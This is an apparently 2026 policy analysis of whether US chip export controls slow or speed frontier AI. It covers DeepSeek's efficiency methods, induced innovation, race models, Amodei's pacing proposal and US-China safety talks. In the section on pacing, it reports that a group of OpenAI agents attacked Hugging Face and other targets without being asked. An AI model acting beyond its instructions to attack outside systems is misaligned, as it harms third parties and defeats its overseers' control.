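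The clearest response to the controls is DeepSeek's communication scheduling. Its DualPipe system lets chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit. This is more valuable on an H800, which transfers data at 400 gigabytes a second, than on an H100, which transfers it at 900, because each transfer takes more than twice as long. H100s also spend time waiting for data, so their owners benefit from the method too, but less.

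DeepSeek later worked on reducing the computation needed for long texts. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a scoring step that takes little computation to choose which earlier tokens to process in full. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds compression, which merges groups of tokens into single entries before the model processes them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for stored information about earlier tokens that V3.2, DeepSeek's earlier sparse-attention model, would need.

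The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each method works.

| Method | What it saves | Limit it addresses | Value on unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention memory | Up to 93.3% of the memory for earlier text | Memory, which the H800 had in full | High |
| Sparse expert layers | Work on about 94% of the parameters for each token | General shortage of compute | High |
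| 8-bit training | Up to half the calculation time | General shortage of compute | High |
| Communication scheduling | Time spent waiting for data | The H800's slow connection | Lower |
| Compressed and sparse attention in V4 | 73% of operations per token in very long texts, compared with V3.2 | Cost of long texts | High |

The scheduling worked around a legal limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth that lasted only a year. The October 2023 rules banned the H800, and Nvidia's later chips for China had less processing power instead of less bandwidth.

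### Designing for Huawei's chips

As Chinese laboratories switch to Huawei's chips, the controls could shape their methods more directly. DeepSeek tested V4's communication method on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method divides the model's experts into small groups, called waves, so that the chips can start calculating once one wave's data arrive, while the next wave's data are still on their way. It ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast on tasks where delays matter most.

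This work led to a design rule that any chipmaker could use. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of connection speed supplies enough data for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Beyond that point, a faster connection adds little, so DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for this ratio rather than ever-faster connections. The rule helps companies with slow connections most, but it could also keep an American chip designer from devoting silicon to speed that its customers cannot use.

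Testing one component on Ascend chips is much easier than training a whole model on them, which DeepSeek tried to do with R2 before giving up. Much of the work of adapting models to Huawei's chips is also useless to laboratories that don't own any. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, for example, describes in detail how to run DeepSeek's models on one Huawei system. Engineers who do this work have less time to develop methods that everyone could use, so the controls may divert research effort as well as prompt it.

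### Whether scarcity caused the advances

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), the best-known statement of the scarcity argument, argues that American engineers with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, and that Chinese companies are finding efficient training methods "as a direct result" of the controls. Economists call this induced innovation, in which scarcity of an input steers research towards ways of using less of it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same claim about Chinese developers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) also describes Chinese laboratories as working around their hardware limits, and credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data.

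At about the time of the Brookings article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so a new model should cost a quarter to a third as much to train as an equally good American model from the previous year. He judged V3 to be worse than those American models by about a factor of two in compute, so even an eightfold saving would have been "on trend".

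Amodei's figures roughly hold up. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was 5.5 times cheaper. He compared V3 with American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling this for V3's lower quality gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times. If costs fall only threefold a year, the expected saving is 3.8 to 5 times, which would put V3 slightly ahead of the trend.

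Even if V3 was on trend, that would not show what caused its efficiency, because DeepSeek might have fallen behind the trend if it had not been short of chips. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter controls. But he called DeepSeek's work on attention memory and expert layers innovative and credited it to talented engineers. He thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American laboratories, so the controls were not the main cause.

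Chinese founders, however, call export controls the main constraint on their work, ahead of money or engineers, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) by FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek also acknowledges limited access to chips as a significant obstacle. These accounts are second-hand, and founders who want more chips have a reason to complain. If they are accurate, they support Brookings against Amodei on whether the shortage was real, but they weaken its case that the shortage inspired Chinese developers, who say it slowed them down.

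DeepSeek also needed many chips to develop its methods. Amodei cites reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. If all of them had been H800s, together they could have completed V3's final training run in about 56 hours. Experiments, failed runs and serving customers probably used far more compute than that run.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the controls with all these methods. DeepSeek published its design for expert layers in January 2024, three months after the H800 ban, so its researchers must have done much of the work while the company could still buy chips with an H100's processing power. American laboratories have strong reasons to save compute too. Anthropic rents chips from xAI at high cost, which hardly fits Brookings's description of easy access to unlimited compute.

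Scarcity seems to have caused much of the communication scheduling and sped up some of the other work. It probably did not cause most of the methods that are useful on any chip.

### What happened around the American announcements

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data on how Chinese developers responded. It counts how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, copied projects into their own accounts (called forking) in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

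Around these events, forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. Jin and colleagues also looked at other kinds of projects, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub. They describe the result as an association and do not claim the controls caused it.

The study classifies developers by country very roughly. It infers a developer's location from the time of day and counts every fork in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese. GitHub's records use universal time, so those hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Forks also measure interest in open models better than they measure new methods, because most people who copy a model's code do not improve it.

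A second part of the study, which is closer to the question, counts papers about using less compute, memory or energy-hungry hardware, and finds that China's output rose relative to America's after the October 2022 rules. But the comparison uses the number of these papers, not their share of each country's research, and China's AI research was growing overall. Suppose a tenth of each country's papers are about efficiency. If Chinese researchers go from 100 papers to 200 while Americans go from 100 to 150, China's count of efficiency papers rises by five more than America's, even though the share of its research on efficiency hasn't changed.

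Comparing the share of each country's papers would remove that problem, but not the effect of the ChatGPT boom, which began soon after the first chip controls and made large models, and research on running them cheaply, much more popular. The study makes it more plausible that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but it is weak evidence that the controls produced better methods.

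### Whether American laboratories adopted the methods

DeepSeek made its methods easy to copy by publishing its models' weights and releasing an Nvidia version of the code for V4's communication method. People with unrestricted hardware use this work. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran the smaller version of V4 on two Nvidia B200s, which the controls keep out of China. It ran the model with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, which includes a component for DeepSeek's kind of sparse attention.

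Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers and found that researchers at American companies also discuss Chinese models. A mention may mean only that the researchers tested a model or compared it with their own. American patents hardly ever mention DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. Jin and colleagues suggest that companies avoid the names out of legal and political caution, so patents probably understate how much companies use Chinese models. Neither the papers nor the patents show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds its best systems with DeepSeek's methods.

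Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether the whole field uses these efficiency gains. A laboratory might have adopted compressed attention memory after reading DeepSeek's papers, or it might have had a better method of its own for years. Outsiders would see the same thing in both cases, but Chinese research sped up frontier progress only in the first. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that frontier companies can keep their innovations from spreading, including innovations that work only with their own combination of models and hardware.

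Amodei expected American laboratories to apply any of DeepSeek's innovations that they had not already discovered. Rhodium Group also expected developers outside China to adopt them. These predictions are well informed, but they do not show that adoption took place. Some adoption is still likely, because the methods are public, take few resources to try and are valuable to laboratories that cannot get enough chips.

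Ideas also flow into China. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed five. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so this count probably overstates China's share. V4 also uses Muon, a training method that other researchers published in 2024. Without DeepSeek, American laboratories would have lost one contributor to a large shared pool of research.

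### Whether cheaper models raise the frontier

DeepSeek's models have not advanced the frontier. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning. DeepSeek could still have sped up frontier progress if leading laboratories used its methods to get more from their chips.

Both Amodei and Rhodium Group expect laboratories to spend any savings on larger models rather than buy fewer chips. If so, an efficient training method advances the frontier once a leading laboratory adopts it. Methods that make models cheaper to run can also help, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of practice answers. DeepSeek lists writing these answers among the tasks that gain most from V4's communication method.

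Low prices, however, are poor evidence of frontier progress. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, a model of similar ability. This made an existing capability cheaper for customers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models, and distillation does not help a leader.

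### Why more chips might have produced more methods

The opposite argument is that Chinese researchers would have contributed more to the field with more chips, since there is evidence that many of the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines its own small-scale experiments with published estimates to account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, for a model trained with a 2023 budget. Replacing an older design, which read text one word at a time, with the transformer behind today's language models made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. For a very small training run, the gain from all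 the methods together might be only about 20-fold.

Good methods are hard to find without many chips because a change that would transform a large model may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A laboratory that can run only small experiments may therefore abandon it. The study concludes that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

The study relies on very small experiments and covers methods only up to 2023. It also measures efficiency by the number of operations, so it would miss most of the benefit of compressing attention memory and scheduling communication, which mainly save memory and time.

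Cunningham and colleagues show how strongly scale could matter. Researchers usually assume that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Under that assumption, better algorithms help every laboratory by the same percentage. In an extreme alternative,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so algorithms help only as far as a laboratory has the compute to exploit them. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 20, capability is 100. Doubling *A* changes nothing, but doubling *T* raises capability to 400. A laboratory in this position would gain far more from extra chips than from better methods.

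They also offer another explanation for the scale effect. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because laboratories were building ever larger ones. This is also induced innovation, but it doesn't support the claim that scarcity produced gains for the whole field. If researchers find methods that suit their own circumstances, Chinese laboratories with fewer chips should find methods that work best at a smaller scale, and the leading American laboratories would gain less from them.

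Barnett, by contrast, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, counting the experiments in the original papers, and found that about half would have been possible with only eight H100s. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for such research. If he is right, giving Chinese laboratories more chips would not have produced many more methods.

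Barnett's estimates cover only innovations in pre-training, and they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to check that a method still works in a large model. The compute used for an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If hardware needs keep growing too, the median innovation in 2028 would require about 1,000 H100s. A laboratory with 50,000 chips could run at most 50 experiments of that size at once, even if it used all its chips for them. Barnett acknowledges that researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation.

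Better training data may matter more than any of these methods. Epoch AI suggests that improvements in data could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in model design since GPT-2 (2019) with changes in training text. They say a naive reading of their result is that better data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. If so, both sides of the dispute over DeepSeek's designs are arguing about a fairly small part of the total progress.

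### What the effect could be in days

Suppose that methods first published in China now let the leading American laboratory get 20% more out of its compute. Amodei describes gains of this size as small and frequent. The outcome then depends on how much Chinese researchers would have contributed without the controls:

- **Scarcity helped.** If the chip shortage inspired a quarter of these gains, the laboratory would otherwise have gained only 15%. The time-shift formula puts the frontier five to eight days ahead.
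- **Scarcity hurt.** If Chinese laboratories would have had twice the compute, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, they would have produced 41% more. The laboratory would then have gained 28% instead of 20%, so the controls delay the frontier by 7 to 12 days.

Both calculations assume that effective compute grows by a factor of 7.5 to 25 a year. They probably overstate the effects, since American laboratories would have discovered some of the methods themselves, and borrowing a method helps them only until they would have found it. The 20% starting point is also a guess that nobody outside the laboratories can check. A reasonable estimate is that the controls, through their effect on Chinese research methods, have moved the frontier by no more than about a week in either direction.

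### How to tell which claim is right

The November 2026 rule on remote access could test the two claims, because it affects laboratories that rent compute overseas, such as Moonshot, much more than companies with stockpiled chips, such as Alibaba and Tencent. If scarcity produces better methods, the laboratories that lose the most compute should contribute more over the next two years, relative to their earlier record and to the less affected companies. If research depends mainly on chips, they should contribute less.

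The count should include only methods that other developers adopt, weighted by how much compute each saves in large models. Counting papers would not distinguish between the claims, because a laboratory short of chips will probably publish more about using them efficiently whether or not it succeeds. Moonshot might also publish less because it has lost money and staff or become more secretive. Tighter limits on distillation could slow Chinese companies over the same period.

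Comparing the finished models would avoid some of these problems. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models that separates the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, and company-specific advantages. Researchers could apply the same method to Chinese companies before and after the rule. A rise in the company-specific advantage of the hardest-hit laboratories would support the scarcity argument, even if those laboratories had stopped publishing. For this test to work, researchers would need to estimate how much compute each laboratory used and how much it distilled.

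To find out whether a Chinese method helps at the frontier, a lab would have to train models of several sizes with and without it, and see whether the advantage grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Only a company with very many chips could do this at the largest sizes, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

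## Testing whether rivalry speeds up the leading laboratories

The controls may also change how hard the leading laboratories push. The effect depends on whether a close Chinese rival makes American laboratories move faster, and on whether the controls have narrowed the gap, widened it or made the rivalry more hostile. If a close rival does make them move faster, the controls slow frontier progress by keeping China further behind. But the controls could speed up progress if hostility matters more than closeness, because they may make the rivalry more hostile.

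The controls have almost certainly put China further behind American laboratories, since doubling its compute would bring its systems forward by roughly three to nine months. It is less clear whether American laboratories would respond if China were that much closer, or whether the controls have made China more hostile.

### What race models predict

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a patent race in which two firms must each complete a series of steps to win. A firm that spends more can expect to finish its next step sooner, but the timing also depends on luck. Both firms spend most when they are level. As the gap widens, the follower becomes less likely to win and spends less, which lets the leader cut its spending too, though it still spends more than the follower.

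If AI worked this way, the controls would slow the frontier by widening the American lead. But the model has only two firms, racing to a finish line for one prize. AI developers sell each new system, so even a developer with no close rival earns money sooner by improving sooner.

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compares British companies' patents from 1973 to 1994 with how competitive their industries were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. The proposed explanation is that competition pushes evenly matched companies to innovate to escape it, but discourages companies that are behind, because catching up would earn them little. In the paper's model, a leader one step ahead stops innovating, because the follower can always copy the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind.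 Chinese laboratories follow American ones through distillation, much as in the model, yet the American laboratories have kept innovating. Each advance brings them new customers, and other American laboratories are close behind them.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman apply the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most left over builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of safety. Enmity is how much a team dislikes losing to a rival, and it ranges from 0, where the team is just as happy for the rival to build safe AI, to 1, where it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

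When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than this, the follower would do better to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. Widening the lead to 0.3 raises it to 0.75. But if the measures that widened the lead also raised enmity to 0.6, safety falls back to 0.5. Controls that make a rival both more distant and more hostile could therefore leave the leader no more cautious than before.

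The model assumes that safety affects a team's progress only by slowing it, and that the teams choose only once. Adding teams to the model makes the outcome more dangerous, which matters because the United States has several frontier laboratories of its own.

### When a wider lead stops mattering

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those other laboratories. The leading American laboratory can either work as fast as possible or take its time. Staying ahead is worth 100 to it, and rushing subtracts 20, which covers both money and the risk of accidents.

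| Rivals | Chance of staying ahead if it takes its time | Chance if it sprints | Value of sprinting, before its cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Chinese rival | 60% | 90% | 30 | Sprint |
| Distant Chinese rival | 90% | 98% | 8 | Take its time |
| Close Chinese rival and an American one | 30% | 72% | 42 | Sprint |
| Distant Chinese rival and an American one | 45% | 78% | 33 | Sprint |

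When the laboratory's only rival is Chinese, widening the lead makes it take its time instead of sprinting. The last two rows add an American rival. The laboratory has a 50% chance of staying ahead of that rival if it takes its time and an 80% chance if it sprints. Multiplying these by the chances of staying ahead of the Chinese rival gives the figures in the table. A wider lead over China still makes sprinting less valuable, but the laboratory sprints whether the lead is wide or narrow.

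A larger prize has the same effect. Even with a distant Chinese rival and no American one, sprinting is worth its cost if staying ahead is worth more than 250, because 8% of 250 is 20. Someone who believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world should therefore want to sprint at almost any distance from a rival.

### What happened after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 came close to an experiment, because China suddenly seemed much nearer to catching up while the chip rules and the American laboratories' resources stayed the same. According to 80,000 Hours, the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

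The fall in Nvidia's shares is poor evidence of a race. Investors seem to have worried that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, whereas a race would increase it. Spending on chips kept rising, but much of it was already planned. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, the day after R1's release, too soon for it to have been a response.

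The laboratories' public reactions are also ambiguous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had already announced in December that the launch would be around the end of January. Releasing a finished model earlier also does not speed up the laboratory's research.

DeepSeek's R1 surprised the laboratories less than it surprised investors. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that Anthropic had thought for over a year that DeepSeek was probably China's most capable laboratory. In his view, one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. A fifth or sixth competitor should change the leading laboratories' behaviour less than a second one does.

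Progress data do not show an effect either, since the accelerations in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began before R1. A small acceleration after R1 could easily go undetected, so the data rule out only a large effect.

The clearest response to R1 was political. Within days, Amodei argued that it made the controls even more important. At a Senate hearing, Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, compared controls without tariffs to whack-a-mole, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reports that in March, Anthropic asked the government for stronger chip controls and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. A closer rival can therefore lead to tighter controls, so periods when both the rules and the race intensified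 are not a reliable guide to the controls' effect.

### Competition with China as a political argument

Fear of China could lead governments to speed up frontier AI progress by removing rules or helping companies build data centres. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters had warned that the United States would lose to China without it. In March of that year, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google also described a global competition that policy would decide.

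Blocking these rules may do little to speed up the laboratories, because many of the rules require little of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* examines the most discussed state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which, among other things, require the largest companies to publish the document that describes how their models should behave. If such rules delay a laboratory by a few days a year, blocking them saves only those days. Rules that limit training or delay new models would slow laboratories far more.

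Government help with construction could have a larger effect. The White House's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for faster permits for data centres and power infrastructure. After early 2028, electricity could limit American laboratories more than chips do. If competition with China persuades officials to approve more sites, the laboratories will be able to use more compute from then on.

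The size of the American lead probably doesn't change how politicians use this argument, though. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In September 2026, Trump cited the lead as a reason to keep going, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China led. People who think that much depends on winning have a reason to hurry whether the lead is six months or twelve.

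Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's controls partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would gain irreversible dominance. That belief encourages both export controls and haste in AI development, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

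### How close the American laboratories are to each other

Amodei estimates that the American frontier laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The gap between leading models is also small on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points in September 2026, or about seven weeks of progress. That lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two may have been level.

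American laboratories also compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Chinese companies are a smaller commercial threat, with about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks these two companies dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch them. Even if he is right, two evenly matched companies are enough to produce intense effort in Harris and Vickers's model.

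A laboratory that wanted to respond to China would also struggle to get more chips. If fear of China led every American laboratory to order 10% more, many of those orders would only raise prices while supply is short. The laboratories could outbid advertisers and smaller developers, or get more out of their staff and existing chips, but most of them already have strong reasons to do so. A Chinese rival therefore probably puts little extra pressure on American laboratories. It puts more on the US government, which has no comparable reason to fear a domestic company's success.

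### The argument that a lead makes a slowdown possible

Supporters of the controls have recently made a different argument, that a secure lead would let American laboratories slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other is that in July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

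His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others can check its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

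Amodei also asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei again supported both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

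Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also believes talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. The company would gain commercially from the controls it recommends, because its models compete with Chinese ones, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

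A longer lead would let American laboratories slow down more without falling behind. If they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese laboratories kept their normal pace, they would make six months of progress instead of twelve. An American lead of six and a half months would shrink to about two weeks. A twelve-month lead, the low end of what Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure, would shrink to six months.

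Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many China hawks believe that the United States has limited time to use its compute advantage before AI can build its own successors without human help. If that step is as dangerous as they say, the United States can afford to slow down only if China does too, which calls for the strictest controls. The other camp, which includes Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, sees self-improving AI as a normal continuation of progress. It argues that tighter controls speed up China's switch to its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones.

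The hawks' case depends heavily on whether AI self-improvement would give the first laboratory to achieve it a decisive advantage or would take effect gradually. A decisive advantage would make a lead more valuable, but it would also give the leader more to lose by slowing down. Hawks who emphasize this advantage therefore strengthen the case for controls but weaken the hope that the leader will use its lead to be careful.

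The half-speed calculation may also exaggerate how much lead a slowdown needs, because it assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that if American laboratories held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change. Limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project also expects slower progress in the United States to slow China down. ChinaTalk also thinks the true lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves for months.

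If this is right, the United States could slow down with its present lead, and tighter controls are less necessary than Amodei suggests. The existing controls would still have helped make a slowdown possible, since they contributed to that lead. If laboratories succeeded in blocking distillation, China would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would then slow China less.

### Whether laboratories spend a lead on caution

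A wider lead would give American laboratories room to slow down, but they may use it to go faster. Anthropic describes 2026 as a likely breakaway opportunity for American AI, in which more compute leads to better algorithms and then to a lasting lead. A government that accepts this account could decide to extend the lead before slowing down. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension within the industry, where a leading company can do more to encourage safe practices but also speeds everyone up by being ahead. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race as well.

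Anthropic's delay in late 2026 is the best available test. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, Freedom Bunker reports. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic now bars the use of a model that advances the frontier for research on its successors, except safety research, for 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

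These decisions show that a leading laboratory may slow down despite strong competition. The six-week delay is about a fifth of the estimated lead over China, and Amodei called it "very substantial". But the decisions are weak evidence that the controls led to the delay. The lead had averaged about seven months since 2023 and had not clearly grown, while Amodei had come to see more danger after faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face.

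Anthropic risked its position against American competitors when it waited. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic would slow down while Google was moving that quickly, a somewhat closer Chinese rival might not have stopped it from waiting. A supporter of the controls could still plausibly argue that Anthropic would not have waited if a Chinese laboratory had been level with it.

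The US government has so far chosen not to use the lead to allow for more caution. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Without legislation, each company that waits bears the disadvantage alone, and American competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to wait together. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei's second step would therefore need an exemption from that law.

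The year 2027 should provide better evidence. If the pacing argument is right, any increase in China's lag caused by the November 2026 rule on remote access should lead to longer safety tests, more delays or new limits from Congress. Delays would be the strongest evidence if companies attributed them to their larger lead. If companies speed up, or cite the larger lead as a reason to press their advantage, the argument will look weaker. Another serious incident could confound the test, because laboratories might slow down out of fear regardless of what China does.

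### Whether the controls harden China's resolve

Chinese officials were hostile to Amodei's first essay. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

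These statements show how Beijing presents the controls, but they are weak evidence of how hard Chinese laboratories work. China began pursuing AI leadership and its own chips years before 2022, and its laboratories already want to move faster than their chips allow. More determination would affect the world frontier only if it brought them close enough to lead or to put more pressure on American laboratories. So far, the shortage of compute has probably slowed them more than any added determination has sped them up.

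A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raises a more serious difficulty. It models two players and varies the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty over whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. This suggests that sharing evidence about accidents might do more to persuade China to slow down than another chip rule would. But a follower without chips cannot get very far, so controls can still limit the harm to the leader.

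China could also respond in ways that slow AI progress worldwide. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against the rule on remote access. Its options include renewing controls on rare earths and reinstating a suspended ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Restricting minerals that chipmakers or their suppliers need could reduce the global chip supply, though China has good reasons to preserve its trade truce with the United States.

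### Whether the controls prevent an agreement

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could slow frontier AI progress more than any company's voluntary delay. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach undermines progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby also wants serious talks, on the premise that the chip controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Anthropic concludes that the controls have worked, but it also favours talks.

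The events of 2026 show that controls and talks can coexist. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The rule on remote access followed on 16 November, and the two presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

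The talks also delayed tighter controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump postponed some tougher chip limits before the trip, saying he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". Neither his opening remarks nor China's account of the talks mentioned AI chips, and there is no public sign that either side offered to trade looser chip rules for limits on AI.

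It is much less clear whether the talks will slow anyone down. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a misunderstanding without delaying any training runs.

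Mistrust is only one obstacle to an agreement limiting self-improving AI. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering ordinary questions. Even two friendly governments would need inspections or some other way to check that the limit was being followed. Export controls may make China less willing to accept inspectors, but Trump's opposition to global rules already stands in the way of an agreement.

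The controls have therefore not prevented dialogue, and there is no good evidence that they have prevented an agreement. They might still have made one less likely, but nobody can observe how Beijing would have approached the talks after four years of open trade in chips.

### What the effect could be in days

There is no direct measurement to build on, so the following figures are guesses about size.

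- **Less pressure from China.** Suppose that a closer Chinese rival would have led frontier laboratories to outbid other buyers for 2% more compute. By the time-shift formula, going without it delays the frontier by four to eight days.
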